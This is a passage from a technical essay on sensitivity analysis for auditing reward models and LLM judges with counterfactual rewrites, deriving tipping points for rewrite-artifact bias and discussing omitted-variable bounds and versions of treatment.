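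In their simulations with topic models, which describe a document by its mix of topics, an average of 99.98% of documents fell outside that range. Deleting the words that define the attribute before fitting the model cut this to 1.7%. It also reduced the bias of the weighted estimate from 0.09 to less than 0.01, against a true effect of 0.5. Removing everything that predicted the attribute also restored overlap, but it discarded the information needed for adjustment, and the estimate was no better than a naive comparison. Researchers can delete the defining words only if they can list them, which is easier for positive sentiment than for helpfulness.

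Lin and colleagues suggest using the robustness value to balance fidelity against overlap when choosing a description. This is sensible but incomplete, because a richer description also leaves out less of the language, which makes the plausible values of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ smaller. A robustness value of 0.05 for a detailed embedding might therefore be more reassuring than 0.1 for a handful of word categories.

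### Ten word categories with known effects

To test the method, Lin and colleagues took Amazon reviews and the ten categories of the LIWC lexicon that best predicted how many "helpful" votes a review received. They recorded whether each category was present in a review, then replaced the real votes with a weighted sum of the ten categories plus random noise, so they knew the true effect of every category. They treated each category in turn as the attribute and adjusted for two to nine of the others.

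The estimates generally got closer to the truth as the number of categories rose, though for several attributes they did not improve until there were more than five. Fidelity improved and overlap worsened, as expected. The robustness value rose, so for these data the better predictions mattered more than the larger weights.

The result for "netspeak" (internet slang such as "lol") was different in a harder version, where the votes depended nonlinearly on the categories. The robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories and then fell sharply, and the estimate began to drift from the truth. When Lin and colleagues added the last category, $\nu^2$ jumped, which suggests that the other nine together were almost enough to predict whether a review contained netspeak. The fall in the robustness value was a sign of a real problem here, but such a sign would be harder to rely on with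 ordinary text, where the missing language is not just a few word categories from the same lexicon.

### The weight-loss drugs

The other test used Reddit posts by people taking the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide. The drug served as the attribute, and the outcome was whether the person had lost more than 5% of their starting body weight. Other researchers had already extracted both from the posts, and a clinical trial comparing the drugs provided a benchmark. Lin and colleagues estimated the isolated ATT, which is less vulnerable to extreme weights because they arise only when $p$ is close to 1.

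They tried lexicons, embeddings, seven facts about each person extracted by GPT-3.5, and SenteCon, which uses a language model to score a text on a lexicon's categories. Nearly all gave a positive estimate, as the trial did, and a version of SenteCon came closest to the trial's figure. But every 95% confidence interval included zero.

The overlap estimates were erratic. One embedding, MPNet, had a far larger $\nu^2$ than any other description. Several descriptions had a negative $\nu^2$, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise in an estimator that doesn't force the result to be positive. They report that compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers improved their overlap and robustness, but the compressed version of one, RoBERTa, has a negative $\nu^2$, so its improvement is hard to interpret.

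To test whether the best SenteCon estimate was robust, they removed information and measured how much explanatory power was lost. They dropped the categories for movement, science, exercise and healing one at a time, refitting the models each time to calculate $C_Y$ and $C_D$. Omitting language with as much explanatory power as any one of these categories would have lowered the estimate but left it well above zero. They then masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. This removed much more explanatory power, but the lower bound was still positive.

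These benchmarks may be too weak, because exercise and movement overlap in meaning, and removing one category leaves some of its information in the other. The masking is a stricter comparison because it removes the terms most directly connected with the drug and the outcome.

Lin and colleagues call the estimate robust but noisy. It would take a good deal of hidden bias to change the sign of the point estimate, but the data can't rule out an effect of zero even if there is no hidden bias. A robustness value that allowed for sampling error at the same confidence level would be zero. A study that reports only robustness to hidden bias or only statistical certainty can therefore mislead.

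When researchers know the true result, they can work out how strong the missing variables would have to be to explain the error in an estimate. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, did this for GPT-4.1's performance on mathematics problems. They used its results on a well-known set of problems to predict its results on altered versions, adjusting for differences in the text. The predictions were too optimistic, so the researchers increased the assumed strength of the missing variables until the bound reached the true result. The strength required was much greater when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers. This suggests that auditors should not assume a benchmark for this strength from one kind of text applies to another without checking.

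### Simulating the hidden variable

A simpler check is to add an invented hidden variable to the analysis and see how the estimates change. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) used 11 million Reddit posts from 100 communities to study how a post's language affects its chance of a high score. The study controlled for each poster's history, the community and the time of posting. Its model had more than 100 linguistic features, too many for standard sensitivity software to handle.

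They therefore added artificial confounders of varying strength to the model and noted the strength at which an effect disappeared. They measured a confounder's strength by its partial $R^2$ with both the feature and the outcome. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature raises the odds of a high score.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Strength needed to remove the effect |
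|---|---|---|
| Framing that invites discussion | 1.43 | 0.16 |
| Readability | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The strongest variable they had measured, the average score of the author's earlier posts, had a partial $R^2$ of 0.12. Goyal and colleagues consider it unlikely that anything they missed, such as an author's mood or expertise, is stronger. The margin is thin for questions, and several weaker variables acting together could exceed it. The researchers acknowledge that the toxicity effect is fragile. Even the weakest of the four measured variables they list, how often moderators removed the author's posts, had a partial $R^2$ of 0.03. The toxicity effect is highly significant (q < 0.001, after correction for multiple tests), but a weak hidden variable could explain it, which is the reverse of the drug result.

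Simulation is easy to explain and works with any model that researchers can refit, but it shows only the effects of the simulated variables. A real confounder with the same partial $R^2$ might interact with other features and cause more bias, whereas Lin and colleagues' formula covers every hidden variable up to the stated strength.

### What changes with a reward model

Neither Lin and colleagues' study of wording nor Goyal and colleagues' study of Reddit concerns reward models or rewriting. An auditor could apply the formula to existing responses by using the reward as $Y$, and would then have one fewer judgement to make. When people respond to a text, some of the variation comes from differences between readers, so missing language explains only part of the outcome model's error. A reward score has no such variation, so all of the outcome model's error must come from language that the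 description left out, which makes $C_Y$ equal to 1.

This makes the bound much harder to satisfy. With a robustness value of 0.1, missing language that increased the average squared weight by 1% could cancel the effect in the worst case, compared with 10% when it explained a tenth of the remaining variation. Rewriting avoids part of this difficulty because most of the language stays the same within each pair of texts. The auditor doesn't have to describe that shared language in numbers and only has to consider what the rewriter changed.

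## How strong a rewrite artifact must be to overturn a finding

An auditor who rewrites every response twice compares two texts that came from the same original and the same rewriter, so any remaining bias would come mostly from changes the rewriter made to only one of them. Reber and colleagues prove that this bias is zero if accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions and add to the reward independently of everything else. They don't calculate how large it is when one of these assumptions fails. The formulas below are new derivations from their model, and each takes a line or two of algebra.

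### When each direction has its own side effects

Keep the additive reward, in which $g(x, w, z)$ depends on the attribute and $h(x, \xi)$ on the features that the rewriter may change by accident. Now let those accidental changes depend on the instruction. Texts rewritten to have the attribute draw $\xi$ from a distribution $P_1$, and texts rewritten to lack it draw from $P_0$. The expected double-rewrite estimate for one response is then

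$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau] = \big(g(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h]\big) - \big(g(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[h]\big) = \tau + b, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[h]$$

The bias $b$ is the average reward from artifacts in the texts rewritten to have the attribute, minus the same average in the texts rewritten to lack it. The order in which the rewriter produced the two versions doesn't matter, so the ATT, the ATU and the ATE are all off by $b$.

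This kind of bias is hard to notice. A third rewrite doesn't reveal it, because the comparison between the second and third rewrites contains the same bias $b$. The experiments with artificial correlations don't reveal it either, because they can't detect a constant error.

If only one artifact matters and the reward rises in proportion to it, the formula becomes Cinelli and Hazlett's product of impact and imbalance,

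$$b = \gamma\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the reward per unit of the artifact and $\delta$ is how much more of it the texts with the attribute contain. Suppose headings are worth 0.4 points, and that 30% of the lengthened answers have them but only 10% of the shortened ones. Length then appears to be worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points more than it is.

Epidemiologists use the same product. VanderWeele and Arah (2011) derive it in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders* for a hidden trait that people either have or lack. They assume that the trait has the same effect in both treatment groups and that the difference in its frequency between the groups is the same for all kinds of patients. In one of their examples, 67% of heart patients who had bypass surgery got relief from their symptoms, compared with 36% of those who took medicine, a difference of 0.31 (95% confidence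 interval 0.169 to 0.451).

A trait that raised the chance of relief by 0.517 and was 60 percentage points more common among the surgery patients would account for the whole difference. If it were only 30 points more common, a difference of 0.155 would remain, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.296. Once researchers have chosen $\gamma$ and $\delta$, the bias is a constant, so subtracting it moves both ends of the interval by the same amount and leaves its width unchanged. An auditor can subtract an assumed bias from a reward estimate in the same way.

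There is some evidence that rewriters behave differently when adding a behaviour than when removing one. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5-mini rated ordinary rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added a behaviour averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave averages of 9.44 and 8.43. With the paper's own "evidence-guided" rewriting method, GPT-5-mini's averages were much closer, at 9.60 and 9.32. These ratings can't be converted into a value of $b$, because a low rating might mean that the rewriter failed to remove the behaviour, and a clumsy edit doesn't necessarily affect the reward. But they make it harder to assume that adding and removing a behaviour have the same side effects.

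### When side effects build up

A rewriter might treat both directions alike and still leave a little more of its style on a text each time it edits it. Let $\kappa$ be the average reward that the second pass adds by accident. If the original has the attribute, the second rewrite is the version with it, so the estimated ATT is too high by $\kappa$. If the original lacks the attribute, the second rewrite is the version without it, so the estimated ATU is too low by $\kappa$. With a share $p$ of originals that have the attribute, the error in the ATE is

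$$p\kappa - (1-p)\kappa = (2p-1)\kappa$$

This is zero in a balanced dataset, but the ATT and the ATU are still wrong, and the difference between them is off by $2\kappa$. This error could account for some of the difference Reber and colleagues report between the two effects.

In the invented example of the closing summaries, 80 of 100 responses have a summary, and each first rewrite adds polish worth 0.3 points. Suppose that the second rewrite adds another 0.1:

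| | True effect | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| ATU | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| ATE | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The two methods err in opposite directions. A single rewrite compares an unpolished original with a polished text, while a double rewrite compares a polished text with a slightly more polished one. If the only problem is that artifacts build up with each rewrite, and both rewrites push the reward the same way, the true ATT and ATU each lie between their single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates. An auditor who has rewritten everything twice already has both estimates and can report the range.

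We could measure the build-up with a third rewrite. The first and third rewrites follow the same instruction, so they should have the same value of the attribute and the same direction-dependent side effects. Any difference between their average scores comes from the second and third passes. If the third pass adds something, but no more than the second, $\kappa$ is between half and all of that difference.

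### When an artifact changes what the attribute is worth

The additive formula can also fail. Suppose that good formatting is worth $\theta$ more points in a long answer than in a short one. Even if every rewrite has the same side effects on average, the double-rewrite method measures the effect among the rewritten texts, which differs from the effect among the originals by

$$\theta\,(\bar a_{\text{rewrites}} - \bar a_{\text{originals}})$$

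where $\bar a$ is the share of texts with good formatting. If $\theta$ is 0.2, and 90% of the rewrites but only 40% of the originals have good formatting, the two effects differ by 0.1 points.

An auditor who needs the effect among the originals could reduce the gap by starting with responses written by a similar language model, since those would already resemble the rewrites.

These formulas don't apply if the rewriter changes how strongly the attribute is present. One response in the RATE paper's appendix is labeled as negative in sentiment, although it calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o's first rewrite changed this to a "wonderful example", and the second, which should have restored the original sentiment, changed it to a "disappointing example". The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. The estimated effect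 of positive sentiment is therefore about 0.002 with a single rewrite and about 0.052 with a double rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate is larger mostly because the second rewrite is negative, unlike the original.

### A tipping point in reward points

In a hypothetical audit, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.50 reward points with a standard error of 0.05, which gives a t-value of 10 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. This example values an artifact at 2.0 points, the amount the misspelled film review in the RATE paper gained when GPT-4o corrected it (from −7.6 to −5.6). That value is only an illustration because it comes from one pair scored by one reward model.

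The estimate falls to zero when $2.0 \times \delta = 0.50$, which means $\delta = 0.25$. It loses statistical significance earlier, when the bias equals the lower end of the interval:

$$\delta = \frac{0.50 - 1.96 \times 0.05}{2.0} \approx 0.20$$

| Gap in the share of texts with clean spelling | Bias | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
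| 5 points | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 20 points | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 25 points | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

If the rewriter left 95% of the texts with the attribute free of typos but only 70% of the texts without the attribute, the attribute might have no effect.

Such a gap is unlikely with typos. A corrected typo stays corrected in the second rewrite, so corrections build up. Suppose every original is full of typos and each pass cleans up a share $r$ of the texts that still have them. The share of clean texts is $r$ after the first pass and $r + (1-r)r$ after the second, so the gap is $r(1-r)$. This is never more than 25 points, and it reaches 25 only if the rewriter misses half of the misspelled texts. Reber and colleagues report that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. At a rate of 95%, the gap would be just under 5 points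 and the bias about 0.1. Double rewrites therefore handle typos well, even though typos are the artifact that best shows why single rewrites fail. An artifact that one instruction tends to produce and the other doesn't, such as crisper prose in shortened answers, would be a larger threat.

If each text either has an artifact or lacks it, the gap in how often the artifact appears can't exceed 100 percentage points, so an artifact that changes the reward by less than 0.50 points could not explain this finding by itself. Cornfield used the same reasoning about smoking.

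However, several weak artifacts can do together what none of them could do alone. If their contributions to the reward add up, so do the biases:

$$b = \gamma_1\delta_1 + \gamma_2\delta_2 + \dots$$

Suppose that lengthening an answer also tends to add headings, examples, a friendlier tone and a closing offer of help:

| Artifact | Value in points | Gap between directions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
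| Headings | 0.4 | 30 points | 0.12 |
| Examples | 0.4 | 35 points | 0.14 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.4 | 30 points | 0.12 |
| Closing offer of help | 0.3 | 40 points | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.50 |

Each of the four artifacts changes the reward by less than the estimated effect, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would dismiss them all, but together they account for the whole estimate. Artifacts can also offset each other, for instance if the closing offer lowers the reward. But one rewriter's artifacts may well shift the reward in the same direction, since developers train rewriters to write in ways that score well with reward models.

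### Choosing a framework

In a rewriting audit, Rosenbaum's Γ equals 1 by design because every text exists in both versions, but the result can still be biased. An additive bias term such as $b$ describes this problem more directly. *Sensitivity analysis for causal effects with generalized linear models* describes a similar term from Brumback and colleagues, a "confounding function" whose parameters are differences in mean potential outcomes. These parameters are how much the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups would differ even if both got the same treatment. The equivalent for a rewriting audit is how much the average scores of the two sets of rewrites would differ even if the attribute had no effect.

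Another good fit comes from economics. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that pushes people towards a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2025) uses Card's 1993 study of schooling and wages as its example. Men who had grown up near a four-year college had 0.32 more years of education on average than men who had not, and earned 4.2% more. Dividing 4.2% by 0.32 suggests that a year of education raises wages by about 13%.

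The calculation is valid only if living near a college affects wages only through education. But places with colleges may also have better schools, which could raise wages separately. Cinelli and Hazlett's method calculates how strong such side effects of the instrument, or any hidden confounders, would have to be to overturn the result.

In a rewriting audit, the instruction to the rewriter is the instrument, the attribute is the treatment, and the reward is the outcome. An off-target change that affects the reward is a side effect. The auditor controls the assignment by giving every text both instructions, but this doesn't prevent side effects from biasing the estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett explain in *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables using iv.sensemakr* that this bias can occur even when researchers assign the instrument at random.

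The comparison with instruments also shows what to do when the rewriter doesn't always follow its instruction. Suppose the instruction changes the reward by 0.50 points on average but changes the attribute in only 80% of the texts. The effect of the attribute is then 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63 points. This ratio is zero only if the effect of the instruction is zero, so it takes equally strong side effects to cancel either effect, and the tipping point stays at 25 points. The size of the estimate, however, becomes more sensitive to bias. If only half the rewrites changed the attribute, a bias of 0.10 in the effect of the instruction would become a bias of 0.20 in the effect of the attribute.

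Cinelli and Hazlett argue against summarising all side effects in a single parameter like $b$, because when there are several, it combines them in a complicated way that researchers will find hard to judge. They prefer shares of variation and the robustness value, which is about 18% for a t-value of 10 with 2,500 degrees of freedom.

To relate the two scales, suppose the invented audit covers 2,500 texts, half with the attribute and half without, and the auditor uses an ordinary regression. A standard error of 0.05 then means that rewards within each half have a standard deviation of 1.25 points. If 95% of one half and 70% of the other have clean spelling, spelling explains about 11% of the variation in the attribute (below 18%) and about 33% of the remaining variation in the reward (above 18%), and the bias is exactly 0.50. If the shares were 62.5% and 37.5%, the figures would be about 6%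 and 60%, with the same bias. The auditor might have some idea how often a rewriter fixes spelling, but probably not what percentage of the variation this explains.

The robustness value also depends on the design of the audit. Most auditors would compare the texts pair by pair, which removes the variation between topics. This can raise the robustness value a lot, but it doesn't make the finding safer, because the same artifact now explains a larger share of the remaining variation. The tipping point in reward points stays at $\gamma\delta = 0.50$.

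Shares of variation are still useful for judging artifacts that nobody has named. An auditor can count the headings or spelling errors in every rewrite, calculate how strongly they are related to the instruction and to the reward, and judge whether an unmeasured artifact could plausibly be stronger. Cinelli and Hazlett provide bounds for this comparison, including a version for measured variables that the instrument itself may have changed. In the study of wages, hidden variables explaining 0.67% of the remaining variation in both the instrument and wages would have been enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The finding is fragile, since a hidden variable as strong as race, or as living in a metropolitan area, could also overturn it.

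Their method also helps auditors interpret large t-values. If hidden variables explain 1% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, a result needs a t-value of 2.28 to stay significant with 1,000 degrees of freedom, 5.14 with 100,000, and 12.01 with a million. The invented audit's t-value of 10 is well above the roughly 2.5 it needs, but would be too low if it came from a million texts.

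$b$ in reward points is probably the best headline figure, because readers can compare it directly with the estimated effect and with the value of particular artifacts. A report can still address Cinelli and Hazlett's objection by listing the known artifacts separately and using shares of variation for the rest.

### The nearest published work

Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that computes such a tipping point for a reward model or for a language model used as a judge, though there could be work published elsewhere. Lin and colleagues have the closest method, but they apply it to readers' responses to existing texts. Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase but don't bound the bias that remains.

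*VoirDire* is the paper that comes closest to analysing imperfect rewrites. It combines the scores of several language-model judges, using rewrites to find which patterns in the scores reflect superficial features such as formatting, and then gives those patterns less weight. An appendix gives a limit on how far imperfect rewrites can move the estimated patterns from the true ones. The limit applies when the combined error from unintended changes and noise is less than half as large as the weakest intended signal. For example, an error one tenth as large as that signal moves the estimates by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

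This bound applies to the pattern of a bias across judges, not to whether an attribute's effect on a score is real. It also gives rare mistakes more weight than $\gamma\delta$ does. Because the method works with squared changes in scores, some terms in the bound grow with the square root of how often the rewriter makes a mistake, so a mistake in 1% of rewrites can count for as much as 10% of its full size. By contrast, an average treatment effect depends only on the average change.

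*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) derives a tipping-point condition for a different problem, in which a judge decides whether AI agents have completed their tasks. Researchers can correct for the judge's known error rates, but the correction fails if those rates differ between agents. The condition gives how large the difference must be to reverse a ranking. As an invented example, suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 55%, and researchers believe the judge recognises 90% of successes and 90% of failures. If it actually recognises 97% of the second agent's successes, that agent's corrected score is too high by 0.55 × 0.07/0.8, or about 4.8 points, which removes almost all of the first agent's 5-point lead. As with direction-dependent artifacts, only the difference between the two sides matters.

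*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee about bias. It measures how much a judge's scores move when answers are reformatted or changed in similar ways, then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. This guarantees that a random change of the same type will rarely move the adjusted scores by more than a chosen amount. The theorem sets an upper limit on the noise but no lower limit, so the guarantee seems to come mostly from the shrinking. In the paper's tests, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The guarantee applies to one batch of answers and to biases no larger than those measured, so it doesn't cover the unknown artifact that a sensitivity analysis is meant to address.

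*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) estimates how common something is from labels that language models assign. Because the models may share mistakes, the paper reports a range and narrows it using validated limits on the models' accuracy. An auditor could similarly check a few hundred rewrites by hand for one artifact to get upper and lower limits for its $\delta$. To find its $\gamma$, the auditor could add the artifact to texts with a script and change nothing else. This works for headings or misspellings but probably not for tone.

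*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the data generally can't determine how much a judge's bias contributed to a particular item's score, so statistical corrections for that bias reflect researchers' starting assumptions. Bias towards whichever answer comes first is the exception, because researchers can show the judge the same pair in both orders. When nobody can isolate a rewrite artifact, the double-rewrite estimate equals the effect plus the artifact, $\tau + b$, and more scoring can't separate them. This is a reason to avoid reporting a "corrected" effect, since subtracting a guess for $b$ makes the result depend on that guess. The value of $b$ that would overturn the finding depends only on the estimate and its standard error.

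## Whether an attribute has one effect to bound

A tipping point analysis treats an estimate as a true effect $\tau$ plus a bias $b$, and finds the bias that would account for the whole estimate. This assumes that the attribute has one true effect. That is probably true of whether a film review starts with a vowel, but perhaps not of helpfulness. A rewriter can make an answer more helpful by correcting a mistake, adding an example or explaining a term, and each of these may change the score by a different amount. "The effect of helpfulness" could then mean any of several numbers, and it would make no sense to bound the estimate's distance from the true one.

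### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, takes an example from Miguel Hernan's 2016 article *Does water kill?* During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow worked out that the water was killing people. But "does drinking water kill?" is too vague to have an answer. Lundberg adds details one at a time, until the question is whether a single mouthful from the Broad Street pump during a particular eleven-day period, with no rehydration treatment for any diarrhoea that follows, is deadlier than drinking only from other pumps. Hernan advises adding details "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

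VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the assumption formally. Let $Y_j(a, k)$ be the outcome for person $j$ under version $k$ of treatment $a$. Treatment variation irrelevance means that the version makes no difference:

$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for all } j, a, k, k'$$

Surgery violates this if a patient would do better with one surgeon than another. In an audit, $j$ is a response, $a$ is the value of the attribute, $k$ is the way the text gets that value, and $Y$ is the score. VanderWeele and Hernan note that the version of a treatment may matter for one outcome but not another. Similarly, two styles of flattery might get the same score from one reward model and different scores from another.

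Yang and colleagues apply this to edited prompts, arguing that every edit is a compound treatment because it changes both the attribute and the words that express it. A researcher can change a patient's gender by swapping the pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and a language model may respond differently to each. They list three remedies from the causal literature: specify the edit so narrowly that the remaining versions don't matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over versions. Their paraphrase test takes the last approach, so it measures the average effect of the particular edits they made, which they acknowledge isn't the effect of gender itself.

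### What an average over versions leaves out

An average effect can be meaningful even if nobody recorded which version each person got, as VanderWeele and Hernan prove. In an audit, the rewriter chooses the versions. If it uses version $k$ in a share $q_k$ of the texts, and that version changes the reward by $\tau_k$ whatever the text, the average effect is

$$\tau_q = \sum_k q_k \tau_k$$

In an invented example, correcting a mistake raises the reward by 1.0, adding an example raises it by 0.4, and adding a warning about exceptions lowers it by 0.6. One rewriter makes these changes in 50%, 40% and 10% of texts, respectively, which gives an average effect of 0.60. Another makes them in 10%, 30% and 60%, which gives −0.14. Neither makes any off-target changes, so both estimates are unbiased, but they have opposite signs. An auditor who used only the first rewriter would report a tipping point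 of 0.60, and searching for artifacts would not reveal that another rewriter could reverse the sign.

VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current way of assigning versions. They still think the average is often the right quantity for policy, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation. But a language model in training can use the highest-scoring version in every answer, so an auditor who wants to predict the results of training may care more about the 1.0 than about the 0.60.

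The versions of an attribute in the audit may also differ from those the language model would use. For example, GPT-4o may make an answer helpful in different ways from the language model that a developer is training. According to the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), one condition for drawing causal conclusions from observational data is that the treatments correspond to well-defined interventions that match the versions in the data.

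### Longer, but with what added?

No rewriter can literally follow Reber and colleagues' instruction to make an answer longer and change nothing else, because a longer text must contain something the shorter one lacks, whether repetition, filler or new facts. One answer in their appendix lists the advantages of solid-state drives in fragments such as "Smaller form factors available". GPT-4o lengthened it by explaining the items, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. GPT-4o then shortened the result but kept at least some of the explanation, and the score fell only to 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with a single rewrite and 0.010 with a double rewrite. Tidier formatting probably accounts for some of the difference between these estimates, but explanation that both rewrites contain may also contribute.

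Whether the added explanation is an artifact depends on what the auditor means by length. Suppose that lengthening an answer raises its reward by 0.50 points, of which 0.05 comes from the extra words themselves, 0.35 from new detail and 0.10 from corrected grammar:

| Meaning of "longer" | True effect | Bias in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More words with the same content | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| More words through added detail | 0.40 | 0.10 |

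The same data show mostly an artifact under one definition and mostly a real effect under the other. A sensitivity analysis can't show which definition to use, because that depends on the auditor's purpose. A developer who worries that training will produce padding needs the 0.05 figure. One who wants to know whether training will make answers longer at all should count the added detail as part of the effect, since a language model could well lengthen its answers by adding detail. The corrected grammar is an artifact in both cases, because a writer can fix an answer's grammar without making it longer.

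### Responses that have no counterpart

Some responses have no counterfactual version that differs only in the attribute. One response to someone who wanted to fold clothes uniformly asked whether the clothes should always be "the same size" or "perfectly square". The question is neutral, but the data label it as negative in sentiment. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, and the final version asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A more careful rewriter wouldn't help, because no negative version of this question is otherwise the same.

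Although Reber and colleagues say they avoid datasets with such cases, their appendix includes sentiment estimates for HH-RLHF, the dataset that contains this question.

Sentiment can also be inseparable from the facts. Another HH-RLHF response lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o made it negative by changing this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o reversed the change, the score rose to 0.109. Of the ten responses the paper lists for this dataset, this one has the largest double-rewrite effect, about a third of their total. Unlike a negative film review, which expresses a different opinion, a negative version of a factual answer is often false, and a good reward model should give it a lower score.

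### Counterfactuals from a known process

A researcher who controls how the texts come about can specify exactly what should change along with an attribute. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, did this for three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work from an interview, identifying a disease from a forum post, and rating a job applicant from a personal statement. Equations generate the facts about each person. For example, a nurse's department depends on gender $G$, race $R$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

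$$D = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon$$

where the researchers round the result to one of four departments. GPT-4o then writes the text from these facts, a template and some personal details.

To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one fact and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping the noise, template and personal details fixed. GPT-4o then writes the text again. In one example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. The three datasets contain 3,247 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

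Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test methods of estimating how much a change affects a model's prediction. They studied five models, three of which they had trained for the tasks. In one method, Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text to change the fact. Matching methods instead use similar texts in which the fact already has the new value.

| Method | Average error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering of effects (1 is perfect) |
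|---|---|---|
| Gemini's edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Least accurate matching method | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Most accurate matching method | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The last column shows how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect, so Gemini's edits did about as well as chance. Earlier researchers found the opposite ranking on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with counterfactuals written by people, where edits by language models beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the attribute, so a test based on human edits mostly measures how well a model imitates human editors.

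In the nurse example, a minimal edit changes only the gender, while the counterfactual from the equations also changes the department. The two kinds of counterfactual can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Here they give two values for "the effect of gender", and the researchers had to choose one.

It isn't clear that this ambiguity explains Gemini's poor results. In a smaller test on the job applications, Toker and colleagues compared four prompts. Gemini's average error was 0.54 when they told it to keep all other facts fixed and 0.57 when they let it change the facts that depend on the edited one, although the second prompt is closer to how they define the effect. (The paper's text calls the second prompt the best, but its own table doesn't support this.)

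Ordinary rewrite artifacts may also contribute. GPT-4o wrote the originals and Gemini edited them, so each comparison mixes two writing styles, whereas matching compares texts that GPT-4o wrote. Toker and colleagues didn't test double rewrites, which might have removed some of this bias. They also studied classifiers, not reward models. The most accurate matching method had an advantage with one classifier because it finds similar texts with a trained DeBERTa model. Its lead over Gemini's edits was much larger when the classifier was also DeBERTa (0.16 against 0.50) than when it was GPT-4o (0.48 against 0.58).

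### When one fact suggests another

Even an edit that changes a single phrase can have more than one effect. In survey experiments, researchers often vary one fact in a hypothetical scenario and compare people's answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling a country "a democracy" also changes what people believe about its location, so people's answers may reflect both the country's democracy and its presumed location. The comparison isolates the effect of democracy only if both versions of the scenario leave people with the same beliefs about everything else, a condition called information equivalence.

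Researchers can state the other facts explicitly, but Dafoe and colleagues found that this reduces the problem only for those facts and closely related ones. They also suggest building a natural experiment into the scenario, so that something like chance determines the fact in question. This can reduce the imbalance in all background beliefs, but it adds complications.

A reward model may respond in a similar way. Suppose that answers with citations tended to be more accurate in its training data, and that adding a citation now raises an answer's score. The auditor has correctly measured the effect of adding a citation, but hasn't shown that citations raise the score independently of the accuracy they usually indicate. The measured effect may be enough to predict the results of training, since a language model can add citations without becoming more accurate.

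### Replies to the objection

Some researchers reject the demand for well-defined interventions. Hernan and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is too vague to study, because exercise and liposuction could both reduce weight but have different effects on health. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that requiring well-defined interventions would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes, although they have long done so successfully. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* replies that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can intervene on them.

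Lundberg presents a related argument that smoking and exercise could count as confounders of the effect of weight rather than versions of it. An auditor studying length can likewise treat added detail as a confounder, by comparing long and short answers with the same content. This approach doesn't work for helpfulness, because if accuracy, relevance, clarity and detail all stay fixed, there is little left that could make one answer more helpful than another.

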